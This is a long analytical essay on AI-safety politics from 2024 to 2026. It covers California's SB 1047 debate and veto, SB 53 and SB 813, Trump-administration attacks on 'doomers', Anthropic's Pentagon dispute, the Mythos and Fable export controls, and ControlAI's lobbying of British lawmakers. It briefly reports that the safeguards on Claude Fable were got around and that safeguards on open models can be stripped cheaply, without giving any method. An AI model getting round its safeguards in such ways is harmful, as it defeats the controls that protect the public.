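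The letter from Congress repeated many arguments that industry groups had made. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members as a reason for a veto. A governor could easily have mistaken the industry and the members of Congress for independent sources of opposition.

Lovely also found that three of the letter's signatories, Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had received $4.2m over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software firms in industry groups that opposed the bill. That was nearly half of what their top 20 contributors gave them. The figure includes gifts from employees, and all three represent parts of Silicon Valley, where many such employees live. The three politicians might well have opposed the bill without the money.

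### Objections to the text

Some objections concerned what the bill actually said, and the best of these were reasonable.

Li argued that the shutdown requirement would "devastate the open-source community", because a developer cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Wiener said he had never meant to require developers to do that, and he amended the bill in June to make this clear. Brookings found that the June wording was still ambiguous, because it limited the duty to copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer" without stating the same limit for the original model. The final text applied the limit to the original model as well.

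The amendments left another worry about open models unresolved. Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that openly releasing a dangerous model was not reasonable care. Meta, which publishes its models, had good reason to dislike that prospect, but anyone who worries about misuse would see it as the purpose of the law.

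Opponents also attacked the bill's thresholds. Midha (2024), a partner at a16z, argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview on the firm's website, that a fixed computing threshold would soon cover small companies as training became more efficient and computing cheaper. The $100m cost test, which Wiener had added by amendment, solves most of this problem by excluding models that cost less than that to train. Midha objected that nobody knew whether the cost included salaries or data, but the final text counts only computing, at average cloud prices.

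Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued more convincingly, in a letter to Wiener, that a start-up could be covered, because several that the firm funds had raised well over $100m. But the firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The final bill defines a developer as someone who trains a covered model or fine-tunes one above the thresholds, so a company that made small changes to someone else's model would have had none of the duties listed above.

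On one point, a16z read the bill more accurately than Wiener did. Wiener said companies could not avoid the bill by leaving California, because it applied to any developer that did business there. The firm replied that the text contained no such condition, and the final definition of a developer still does not mention California.

The legislature gave the critics much of what they asked for. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. The Caltech researchers took this to mean a virtually impossible proof of safety, although under the bill's definition it did not mean certainty. The final version required reasonable care, a standard with centuries of legal precedent. Anthropic obtained the largest concession, which was that the attorney general could no longer sue over careless practices unless harm had happened or was imminent. Brookings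 thought this significantly weakened the bill.

Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, and Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, endorsed it. So commercial interest did not push every developer in the same direction. But an amendment that kept the bill's purpose could hardly have satisfied a16z, since Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and penalties only for people who misuse AI.

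### Could developers go to jail?

Y Combinator's letter said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a Politico article, traces this claim to a requirement in the bill that developers certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with its safety standards.

Perjury in California means wilfully stating as true something that one knows is false. Y Combinator's claim was false, because an officer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury. Brookings found a more extreme version of the claim, that regulators could jail people for the "thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Wiener told Politico that the bill was not "going to send anyone to prison". That was slightly too strong at the time, because an officer who deliberately lied to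 the state could have been prosecuted.

In its later letter, a16z defended the worry more carefully. It conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. But it argued that officers would have to swear to guesses about how likely and how severe a disaster was, and would fear prosecution if they left out a risk. Lawyers would then advise them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the statements useless. This criticism is sensible, and the legislature removed the clause before the final votes. Brookings reports that ordinary civil liability for false statements replaced it.

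### The charge of science fiction

Critics also attacked the worries of the people behind the bill. Midha called worries about AI safety "largely science fiction and theoretical", and dismissed the idea that models would go rogue like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The policy director of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said in the statement *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that the legislature was passing laws "based on science fiction fantasies". Lofgren wrote more soberly that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks".

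The bill's definition of critical harm does not mention extinction. One of the three harms it spells out, a model committing crimes with little human supervision, sounds like a film plot, and in 2024 it was fair to call that hypothetical. The other two, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, could result from the human misuse that Midha wanted the government to concentrate on. He and Wiener disagreed about whether the company that builds a model should share responsibility for that misuse.

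The opponents were more accurate about the bill's backers. The Center for AI Safety had published the 2023 statement on extinction. Its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, helped to draft the bill. Wiener and two other sponsors told Lovely that they were far more concerned with catastrophes well short of extinction, and there is no reason to doubt them, but people who fear extinction plainly helped to write the bill. Their fear explains why they wanted it, but has no bearing on whether a company should test a $100m model before selling it.

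The bill's content therefore explains little of the rhetoric. Commercial interest explains more, since the loudest critics had money in AI companies, though Pelosi and the academics may simply have been persuaded. A researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that the requirements "really aren't that bad". Lovely thinks the industry feared the precedent of any binding rule, however light.

### Two polls, two results

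Both sides said that Californians agreed with them. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, polled 1,000 Californians in July 2024, and its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found a clear majority in favour of the bill. A month later the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a Bold Decision poll of 1,005 likely voters. In that poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), far more voters opposed the bill than supported it.

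| | AIPI, July | Rosenblatt, August |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Require companies that develop advanced AI to "conduct safety tests", and make them liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions" | Expose "small startup companies" to possible fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats" |
| Supporters' case | AI may help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None given |
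| Opponents' case | Harm to innovation, red tape, "fear mongering", companies leaving | Companies, investment and jobs leaving |
| Support | 59% | 28% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% |

Supporters led opponents by 39 points in one poll and trailed them by 18 in the other, a difference of 57 points in about a month. Sampling error was about 5 points in the first poll and 3 in the second, too small to explain the difference. The wording probably explains most of it. The August poll did not mention that the bill concerned safety tests or catastrophes, and just before the question, respondents read that AI could bring California $400bn in investment and up to 11 million jobs.

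The chamber told Lovely that its question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. Fines of tens of millions of dollars were possible, but only for a company that had spent very large sums on computing for one model, which a small start-up would be unlikely to do. Wiener said the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". Even with that wording, only a plurality of respondents opposed the bill.

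AIPI's question was fairer but not neutral, since it had the opponents accuse the other side of fearmongering, which may have made them sound shrill. AIPI wrote a third poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and its question put the opponents' case first, including the danger to open-source AI. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it, so the majority didn't depend on AIPI's earlier wording.

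The support was shallow, however. In the July poll, only 47% wanted their own representatives to vote for the bill, and 38% were unsure. But few respondents considered the bill extreme. When AIPI asked whether it went too far, 60% called it "just right", 25% "not aggressive enough" and 14% "too aggressive".

### The votes and the veto

Most legislators voted for SB 1047. The Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. At least two Republicans voted for it in the Assembly. Opposition had grown since May, when only one senator voted no, but opponents were still a small minority.

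Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and gave three main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wrote that regulation should follow empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

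The first reason would justify a broader law and the second a narrower one. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Wiener complained of this inconsistency. The second reason also does not address the bill's premise that a model capable of helping someone build a weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He opened the message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Both a16z and Y Combinator had hired lobbyists with ties to him. The lobbying may have influenced him, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days.

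### SB 53 and SB 813

About a week after the veto, Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, advised supporters of regulation to apply the lessons of SB 1047 to their next attempts. Wiener did so with SB 53, a law on published safety plans that Newsom signed in September 2025.

The press interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* suggests that SB 53 was more popular than SB 1047 because it was less severe. It relied on transparency and self-reporting, and it dropped SB 1047's liability for the harm that models cause. The lower severity is probably the main reason, since the same two politicians, Wiener and Newsom, were involved both times and the central obligation had become much less demanding. The interview also credits SB 53 with sparing start-ups, but SB 1047 had already spared nearly all of them.

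Anthropic, which had stopped just short of endorsing SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of experts to help California develop "workable guardrails". The group included Li, one of the bill's most respected critics.

Some opponents remained. OpenAI told Newsom that AI laboratories should only have to follow federal standards. In a blog post, a16z suggested that some Californian bills might violate the constitutional limits on a state's power over interstate commerce, an argument it had already used against SB 1047. Both objections concern which government should regulate AI, and they support the case for federal pre-emption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws. New York's RAISE Act, another transparency law, was also modest, but a super PAC still targeted one of its sponsors.

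SB 813 became law in September 2026 with the backing of both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's position had changed markedly from a year earlier, and the timing fits two possible explanations. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's request for outside evaluators, which came in the same month, may have influenced the company. It may also have preferred a state law it could accept to a harsher one later.

Midha called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture" while Google and Meta were fighting the bill. That charge is easier to make against the new law, SB 813, because two of the leading developers wanted it.

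## The Trump administration and the "doomer cult", February 2025 to summer 2026

Two of the Trump administration's loudest critics of AI regulation had alleged regulatory capture before they took office. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, did so repeatedly on his podcast in 2023. JD Vance, then a senator, told a hearing in July 2024 that premature rules could "entrench the tech incumbents" (Kahn, 2026, *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*). In 2025 Vance became vice-president and Sacks the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency.

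### From "hand-wringing" to a "cult"

On 11 February 2025 Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of political leaders and technology executives, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. His best-known line was that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Vance, 2025). Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported the speech for the Associated Press as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Vance complained at length about European rules on privacy and online content, and criticized AI executives who talk about replacing workers. But he did not mention extinction or use the word "doomer", and near the end he conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

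The harsher language came later, mostly from Sacks.

- June 2025, "doomer cult". Sacks was speaking at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington, days after Dario Amodei had warned that AI could push unemployment as high as 20%. Struyk, in *Trump AI czar hits back at 'doomer cult' and mass-unemployment fears*, reports that Sacks meant people who favour restrictive regulation, overestimate job losses and underestimate economic growth.
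- August 2025, "doomer" narratives. Sacks rejected forecasts of mass job losses and of one dominant AI model. Fortune (2025) reported his view that competition between several companies was preventing an "Orwellian" outcome.
- 14 October 2025, "fear-mongering". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was going. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. His target was state laws.
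- The same week, "AI safety industrial complex". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, accused safety groups of using one state, California, to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, quotes the post.
- November 2025, "Doomer Industrial Complex". In another post on X, Sacks blamed rich donors for the public's distrust of AI, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*.
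- January 2026, a "fit of pessimism". At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Sacks criticized state laws and Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres, as Bove (2026) reported in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*.

Of these remarks, only the one in November was mainly about warnings of catastrophe. In June, "cult" referred to people who were gloomy about employment, and Amodei's forecast was economic. The White House was using "doomer" as loosely as Andreessen had in 2023.

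### The billion-dollar explanation

Sacks's November post was the most ambitious of these attacks because it tried to explain why Americans distrust AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules for AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She puts the total at more than $1bn. Sacks called this "propaganda money" and cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI did more good than harm.

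The money exists, and a movement that depends on so few donors should expect questions about it. But Roytburg describes the $1bn as spending to study or reduce existential risk, which includes technical research, so not all of it went to publicity. The survey doesn't show that donors changed anyone's mind. Sacks himself said at Davos that optimism about AI was low across Western countries, which suggests a cause beyond American campaigning.

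The public's worries also differ from the donors'. Struyk cites a Pew survey in which more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned about losing jobs to AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in defence of effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly fear cheating, bias and job loss rather than existential risk. He is not neutral, but the Pew result supports him at least on jobs. Weiss-Blatt's claim that the network of safety groups is "a top down one" is better supported than Sacks's claim that it created the public mood.

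### Sacks's case against regulation

His case against regulation is stronger than his account of public opinion. Put as well as possible, it runs like this.

1. The American lead is small. Sacks said in June 2025 that China was three to six months behind. If so, rules that held American companies back by half a year could cost the United States its lead, and China would then set the terms on which everyone else uses AI.
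2. State laws make the delay worse. A company that operates nationwide must comply with every state's rules, even where they conflict, and one large state can in practice legislate for the country.
3. Compliance favours established companies. Anthropic can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over billions of dollars in revenue, and a start-up can't. A company that frightens legislators into acting may therefore gain from the result, even if it believes everything it tells them.

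Vance had sensibly suggested in Paris that when a large company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company.

The capture argument closely resembles Andreessen's story of Baptists and bootleggers, except that Sacks casts Anthropic as both. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz interviewed Sacks, the administration's chief critic of regulatory capture, in November 2025. Their firm's website advertised the episode, in a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), as exposing a "regulatory capture playbook". By then the two hosts were also funding Leading the Future and spending heavily to influence the laws at issue.

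Amodei answered Sacks's October post a week later. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), he stressed how much the company agreed with Trump. It had praised the president's AI Action Plan and held a $200m agreement with the Pentagon. He said he too preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, and that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly. He denied wanting to harm start-ups, saying that tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500m.

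Amodei argued that selling American chips to Chinese data centres endangered America's lead far more than one state law did. The argument was awkward for Sacks, who was "a vocal proponent of loosening" the limits on chip exports, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Someone who thinks the lead is only a few months has a strong reason to keep those limits. The limits also benefit Anthropic by handicapping its Chinese competitors.

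### Who pays for SB 53

The capture claim can be tested against SB 53, which specifies who must do what. It covers only "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out their duties.

| Duty | Revenue up to $500m | Revenue above $500m |
|---|---|---|
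| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No | Yes |

Amodei's "exempt" was slightly too strong, because a smaller company that trained a very large model would still have some duties. But Latham & Watkins, a law firm, also concludes that most of the obligations fall only on large developers, and a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has none. All of the obligations apply to Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $7bn a year in October 2025.

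Most other large companies did not act as if the law protected them. The committee's analysis lists Anthropic as the only AI developer supporting the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded amendments. Some of the biggest companies spent millions of dollars on a last-minute campaign against it, according to Government Technology. The legislature also amended the bill to reduce the cost of compliance, raising the revenue threshold from $100m to $500m and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m.

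It would be reasonable to suspect Anthropic of a narrower version of the charge, that it sought an advantage over large competitors through SB 53. Companies can comply with part of the law by publishing a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, and Anthropic already published those. The law therefore required little extra work from Anthropic and could have required more from large competitors that disclosed less. Anthropic had also proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. But this suspicion concerns competition among very rich companies, whereas Sacks had accused Anthropic of harming start-ups.

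The complaint about a patchwork is also weak here. New York's frontier AI law, as published by the New York State Senate, divides developers into the same two classes as California's SB 53 and repeats some of its wording, so a company could use much the same documents in both states. Sacks's warning about "1,200 different AI laws" is stronger against the many state proposals on other subjects, such as hiring and deepfakes, but Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't make it responsible for those.

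### The Republicans who opposed pre-emption

The administration responded to the patchwork of state AI laws by trying to pre-empt them. Trump's tax and spending bill of 2025 included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove in July. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort after a compromise had failed, and argued that states had to keep protecting children and artists until Congress did. The margin overstates the breadth of the opposition, because even the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once he had lost.

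Trump then tried to limit state regulation of AI without a new law. In an executive order he signed in December 2025, he argued that American companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". A president can't repeal state laws by order, so he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them.

Some Republicans continued to resist. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida objected to taking power over AI away from the states. Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee backed bills to impose safety and transparency requirements on AI companies. In the spring of 2026, administration officials pressed them to weaken or abandon those bills, according to an Axios report cited by Platformer. The right also had professional advocates, such as Brendan Steinhauser, who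 runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a lobbying group in Washington.

Support for AI regulation doesn't follow party lines, but the insults may to some extent. None of the remarks listed earlier named a Republican. In December 2025 Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres and DeSantis called for more limits on them. At Davos a month later, Sacks criticized Sanders's proposal rather than DeSantis's. Sanders's proposal was more drastic, so party may not be the only reason.

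Officials also described safety advocates as partisans. Krishnan wrote that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally been allies of the left. Sacks called the people running Anthropic "committed leftists" and said the company wanted to "backdoor Woke AI". When Reid Hoffman, a Democratic donor whose firm has invested in Anthropic, defended the company in October 2025, Sacks accused him of funding "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, a charge unrelated to the merits of AI regulation.

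This picture has some basis. Amodei had reportedly called Trump a "feudal warlord" in a Facebook post supporting Kamala Harris, and Anthropic hired several officials from the Biden administration. But it leaves out Republicans who wanted similar laws. Blackburn and Hawley talked mostly about children, artists and the power of technology companies, so calling them doomers would have made little sense. Party explains whom officials chose to attack in public better than it explains who threatened their agenda.

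### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI also questioned who was behind its critics. In the second half of 2025, during Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its original charitable structure, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticized it. They included the Midas Project, a small watchdog, and Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's reason publicly that October. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case, and OpenAI wanted to know whether he was funding or coordinating the groups that opposed the company. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that Musk had no part in Encode's work, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, denied receiving money from Musk. Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena that also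 demanded his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He regarded this as an attempt to intimidate critics while the bill was under debate.

A company in a lawsuit may fairly ask whether its opponent is secretly paying for outside support, but it is much harder to see how a legislator's correspondence about a transparency bill would answer that question. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the company's conduct "doesn't seem great". Like Sacks's post about donors, the subpoenas rested on the suspicion that a rich man was behind people who claimed to act on principle, and OpenAI didn't need to call anyone a doomer to raise it. Encode and the Midas Project both denied having such a backer, and OpenAI has not shown otherwise.

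### The Pentagon dispute

In December 2025, Amodei tried to repair the relationship by meeting Trump officials and senators from both parties (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). The relationship collapsed a few months later, though for a different reason.

The Pentagon wanted a contract that would let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to sign without explicit bans on using them in autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with the government and government contractors. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purpose" language.

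The worst personal abuse of Anthropic in this period came out of that dispute. Trump wrote that the company consisted of "leftwing nut jobs". Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called him "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing. The officials were reacting to a supplier that wanted to limit how the armed forces used its product, so these insults do not belong with the attacks on safety advocates, even though they sound like the charge of extremism. People could take either side of the dispute whether or not they believed that AI posed an existential risk.

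The two disputes did share some causes. Amodei told employees in a leaked message that the administration was hostile because Anthropic had not donated to Trump or offered him "dictator-style praise", and because it had supported regulation, spoken openly about job losses and kept to its limits on military use. He later apologized for the tone, but Kahn thinks his explanation is probably right. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, yet officials did not attack OpenAI in the same way, so belief in existential risk was evidently not enough to make a company an enemy of the White House. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became the largest donor to Trump's super PAC, but OpenAI also differed from Anthropic on the contract and on SB 53, so the comparison can't separate the effect of donations from the effect of policy.

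### What changed after Mythos

In the middle of this quarrel, Anthropic built a model that the government couldn't ignore. Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that Anthropic initially gave access to only about 50 companies. When it planned to expand access to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. (Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power left to serve the government, which the company denied.)

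Until then, the administration had been moving in the opposite direction. Trump revoked Biden's order on safety testing on his first day back in office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited" by its standards. After Mythos, officials discussed a formal government review of new models before release, according to a New York Times report quoted by Platformer. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the renamed institute early access to their models. The National Security Agency began using Mythos to search for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products while other officials were defending the supply-chain designation in court and phasing out Anthropic's models.

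In June 2026 the government went much further than SB 1047 or SB 53 would have. After someone found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable, a version of Mythos built for wider release, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had to disable Mythos for all its users for about two weeks. More than 100 independent security experts signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls, arguing that the flaw exposed no capability that other models lacked. The government had relented by the end of the month, but OpenAI had meanwhile withheld the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

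An administration that had called a disclosure law a threat to innovation was now holding back the country's leading models. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, treated the change as a vindication of the people Vance had mocked in Paris. It did vindicate them on AI-assisted cyberattacks, which critics of SB 1047 had dismissed as science fiction and the White House was treating as an emergency within two years. But officials were worried about hackers and foreign governments, and they could act on those worries without accepting any of Yudkowsky's claims about extinction. The new controls also lacked features that safety advocates usually ask for, such as published rules that apply equally to every company. Some critics feared that the administration would use a licensing system to punish models it considered "woke".

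The language changed much less. During the dispute over Fable, an official told Politico that a company can't say its product "might destroy the world" and then not expect the government to intervene. The official was citing Anthropic's warnings as grounds for government control, whereas in October 2025 Sacks had treated them as a way of lobbying for rules that suited the company. But the official still called Anthropic's leaders "politically naive". Sacks had left his post as czar in spring 2026 for a seat on the president's council of science advisers. In August 2026 he was still arguing that proposed AI rules would protect the established companies and could hand the lead to China, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of an episode of his podcast.

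## ControlAI and PauseAI in British politics, 2025 and 2026

British legislators were signing a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI while David Sacks was denouncing a "doomer cult" in Washington. More than a hundred had signed by December 2025. ControlAI persuaded many of the signatories in private meetings, and ministers came to use similar language. But by the end of November 2026, the Labour government still hadn't introduced its promised law to bind the companies that build the most powerful models.

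### How ControlAI found its supporters

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started in the autumn of 2024. García Martínez (2025), who approached members on the group's behalf, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she first looked for people with a known interest in AI, but this was slow. She then wrote to members without an introduction, kept writing to those who didn't answer, and asked the people she met to suggest colleagues. A briefing took about 45 minutes. Most parliamentarians knew AI mainly from occasional use of a chatbot, and one staffer told her ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

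She advises against opening with the claim that AI might cause extinction, because an unknown campaigner then has to prove it. Instead, she showed members the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and let them read the list of signatories, which included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. Some members suspected the chief executives of exaggerating to attract investment. She thought this was a fair concern, and answered that Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks and that some company employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same.

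By May 2025 one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the campaign. She later wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and that the work became easier after 40 or 50, when supporters began to introduce their colleagues. By February 2026 she had held more than 150 meetings, 140 of them first briefings, and over 100 parliamentarians had signed.

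*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post co-written by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the most detailed count. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About half of the politicians ControlAI met who hadn't already backed the campaign signed afterwards. Emails from the public brought in perhaps five to ten more. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on the draft. The total is still fairly easy to check, because ControlAI publishes the names.

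lgonza also compares the campaign with eight others and ranks it among the fastest. Zero Hour, a climate group, needed five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. The comparison flatters ControlAI somewhat, since Zero Hour wanted support for a particular bill and ControlAI's statement doesn't commit anyone to one.

### What they signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. It first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and AI company chiefs have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for its benefits to science, medicine and growth, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

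Several staffers and MPs had told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, but the statement's wording probably helped. Its first sentence reports what other people have said, so it is true whatever a signatory thinks of the risk. Signatories commit only to the views that superintelligence would endanger security and that the government should regulate. The full headline of *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* (Hersey 2025) adds the purpose "to prevent extinction risk", which goes a little further than the statement.

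California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reports both the statement and a much stronger demand from ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, who says countries should prohibit the development of superintelligence. García Martínez writes that the group moved on to the case for a prohibition as members came to understand the subject. Some members came to support one. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), one Labour supporter of the idea asked for a law against pursuing superintelligence. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium. Starting with a small request and following it with a larger one is ordinary lobbying, but it would be a mistake to count all 125 signatories as supporters of a ban.

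Some of ControlAI's supporters want Britain to build more AI. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who campaigns with the group, said success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in British AI (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

The signatories come from most of the main parties. ControlAI's list doesn't give affiliations, but they are public. In May 2026 the list included 44 MPs, about 7% of the House of Commons. Of these, 25 had been elected for Labour and three for the Conservatives. The others were five Scottish nationalists, four Greens, four members of Plaid Cymru, a Liberal Democrat and two members of Northern Irish parties. There were many more Conservatives among the peers, who don't face elections, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister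 for AI. No MP from Reform UK had signed, although 23% of adults in a December 2025 survey intended to vote for that party, according to the report *UK Compass*.

### The march and the newspapers

PauseAI tried to show public support through street protests. Its largest up to then, a march in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people by one estimate. Even twice that number would be a small crowd for London.

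Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, had offered an explanation before the march, saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer. The risk of extinction may also be a poor way to draw crowds, since in one experiment it did less to make British adults willing to act than other AI harms did. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing popular support. But that campaign took twenty years from the founding of its committee to the Act of 1807, and many of PauseAI's supporters don't think they have that long.

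Most of the reporting on ControlAI's campaign took it seriously. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) described a "coordinated call for tougher AI regulation" from across the political spectrum. Ahmed, writing in Fortune, was openly sympathetic and compared the public to a frog in slowly heating water. His article appeared five months after the march and doesn't mention it. The London business paper City AM was less sympathetic. Its *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* put part of the report under the subheading "Calls for red tape" and noted that ControlAI's backers included Jaan Tallinn, whose money was also part of Sacks's case against the American groups. The paper reported Tallinn's backing as a fact about the campaign's funding, without mentioning propaganda.

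### What MPs told a consultancy

ControlAI's meetings are a poor guide to what MPs in general think. The members who accepted an invitation were probably more interested than those who ignored it, and García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor "I think this is stupid".

Teneo, a consultancy that helps companies argue their case, published a survey of 102 MPs in *Persuasion with Precision* (2026). In the first quarter of the year, the polling firm Yonder gave the MPs six arguments against increasing the use of AI in Britain and asked which "would be most persuasive to MPs".

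| Argument | Share of MPs |
|---|---|
| Fraud and abuse | 31% |
| Unpredictable harms | 29% |
| Loss of middle-income jobs | 17% |
| Damage to creative industries | 10% |
| Use of electricity and other resources | 8% |
| Surveillance and bias | 5% |

The argument about unpredictable harms is the closest to the safety advocates' own. In this argument, AI is developing faster than the rules meant to control it and may do large-scale or irreversible harm. Nearly three in ten MPs chose it when asked what would persuade other MPs, which suggests they don't regard it as a fringe worry, though someone could choose it while personally thinking the fear absurd. The summary of the argument also doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence. The sample included 72 Labour members and 21 Conservatives, but too few MPs from other parties to draw conclusions about them.

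### Promises without a bill

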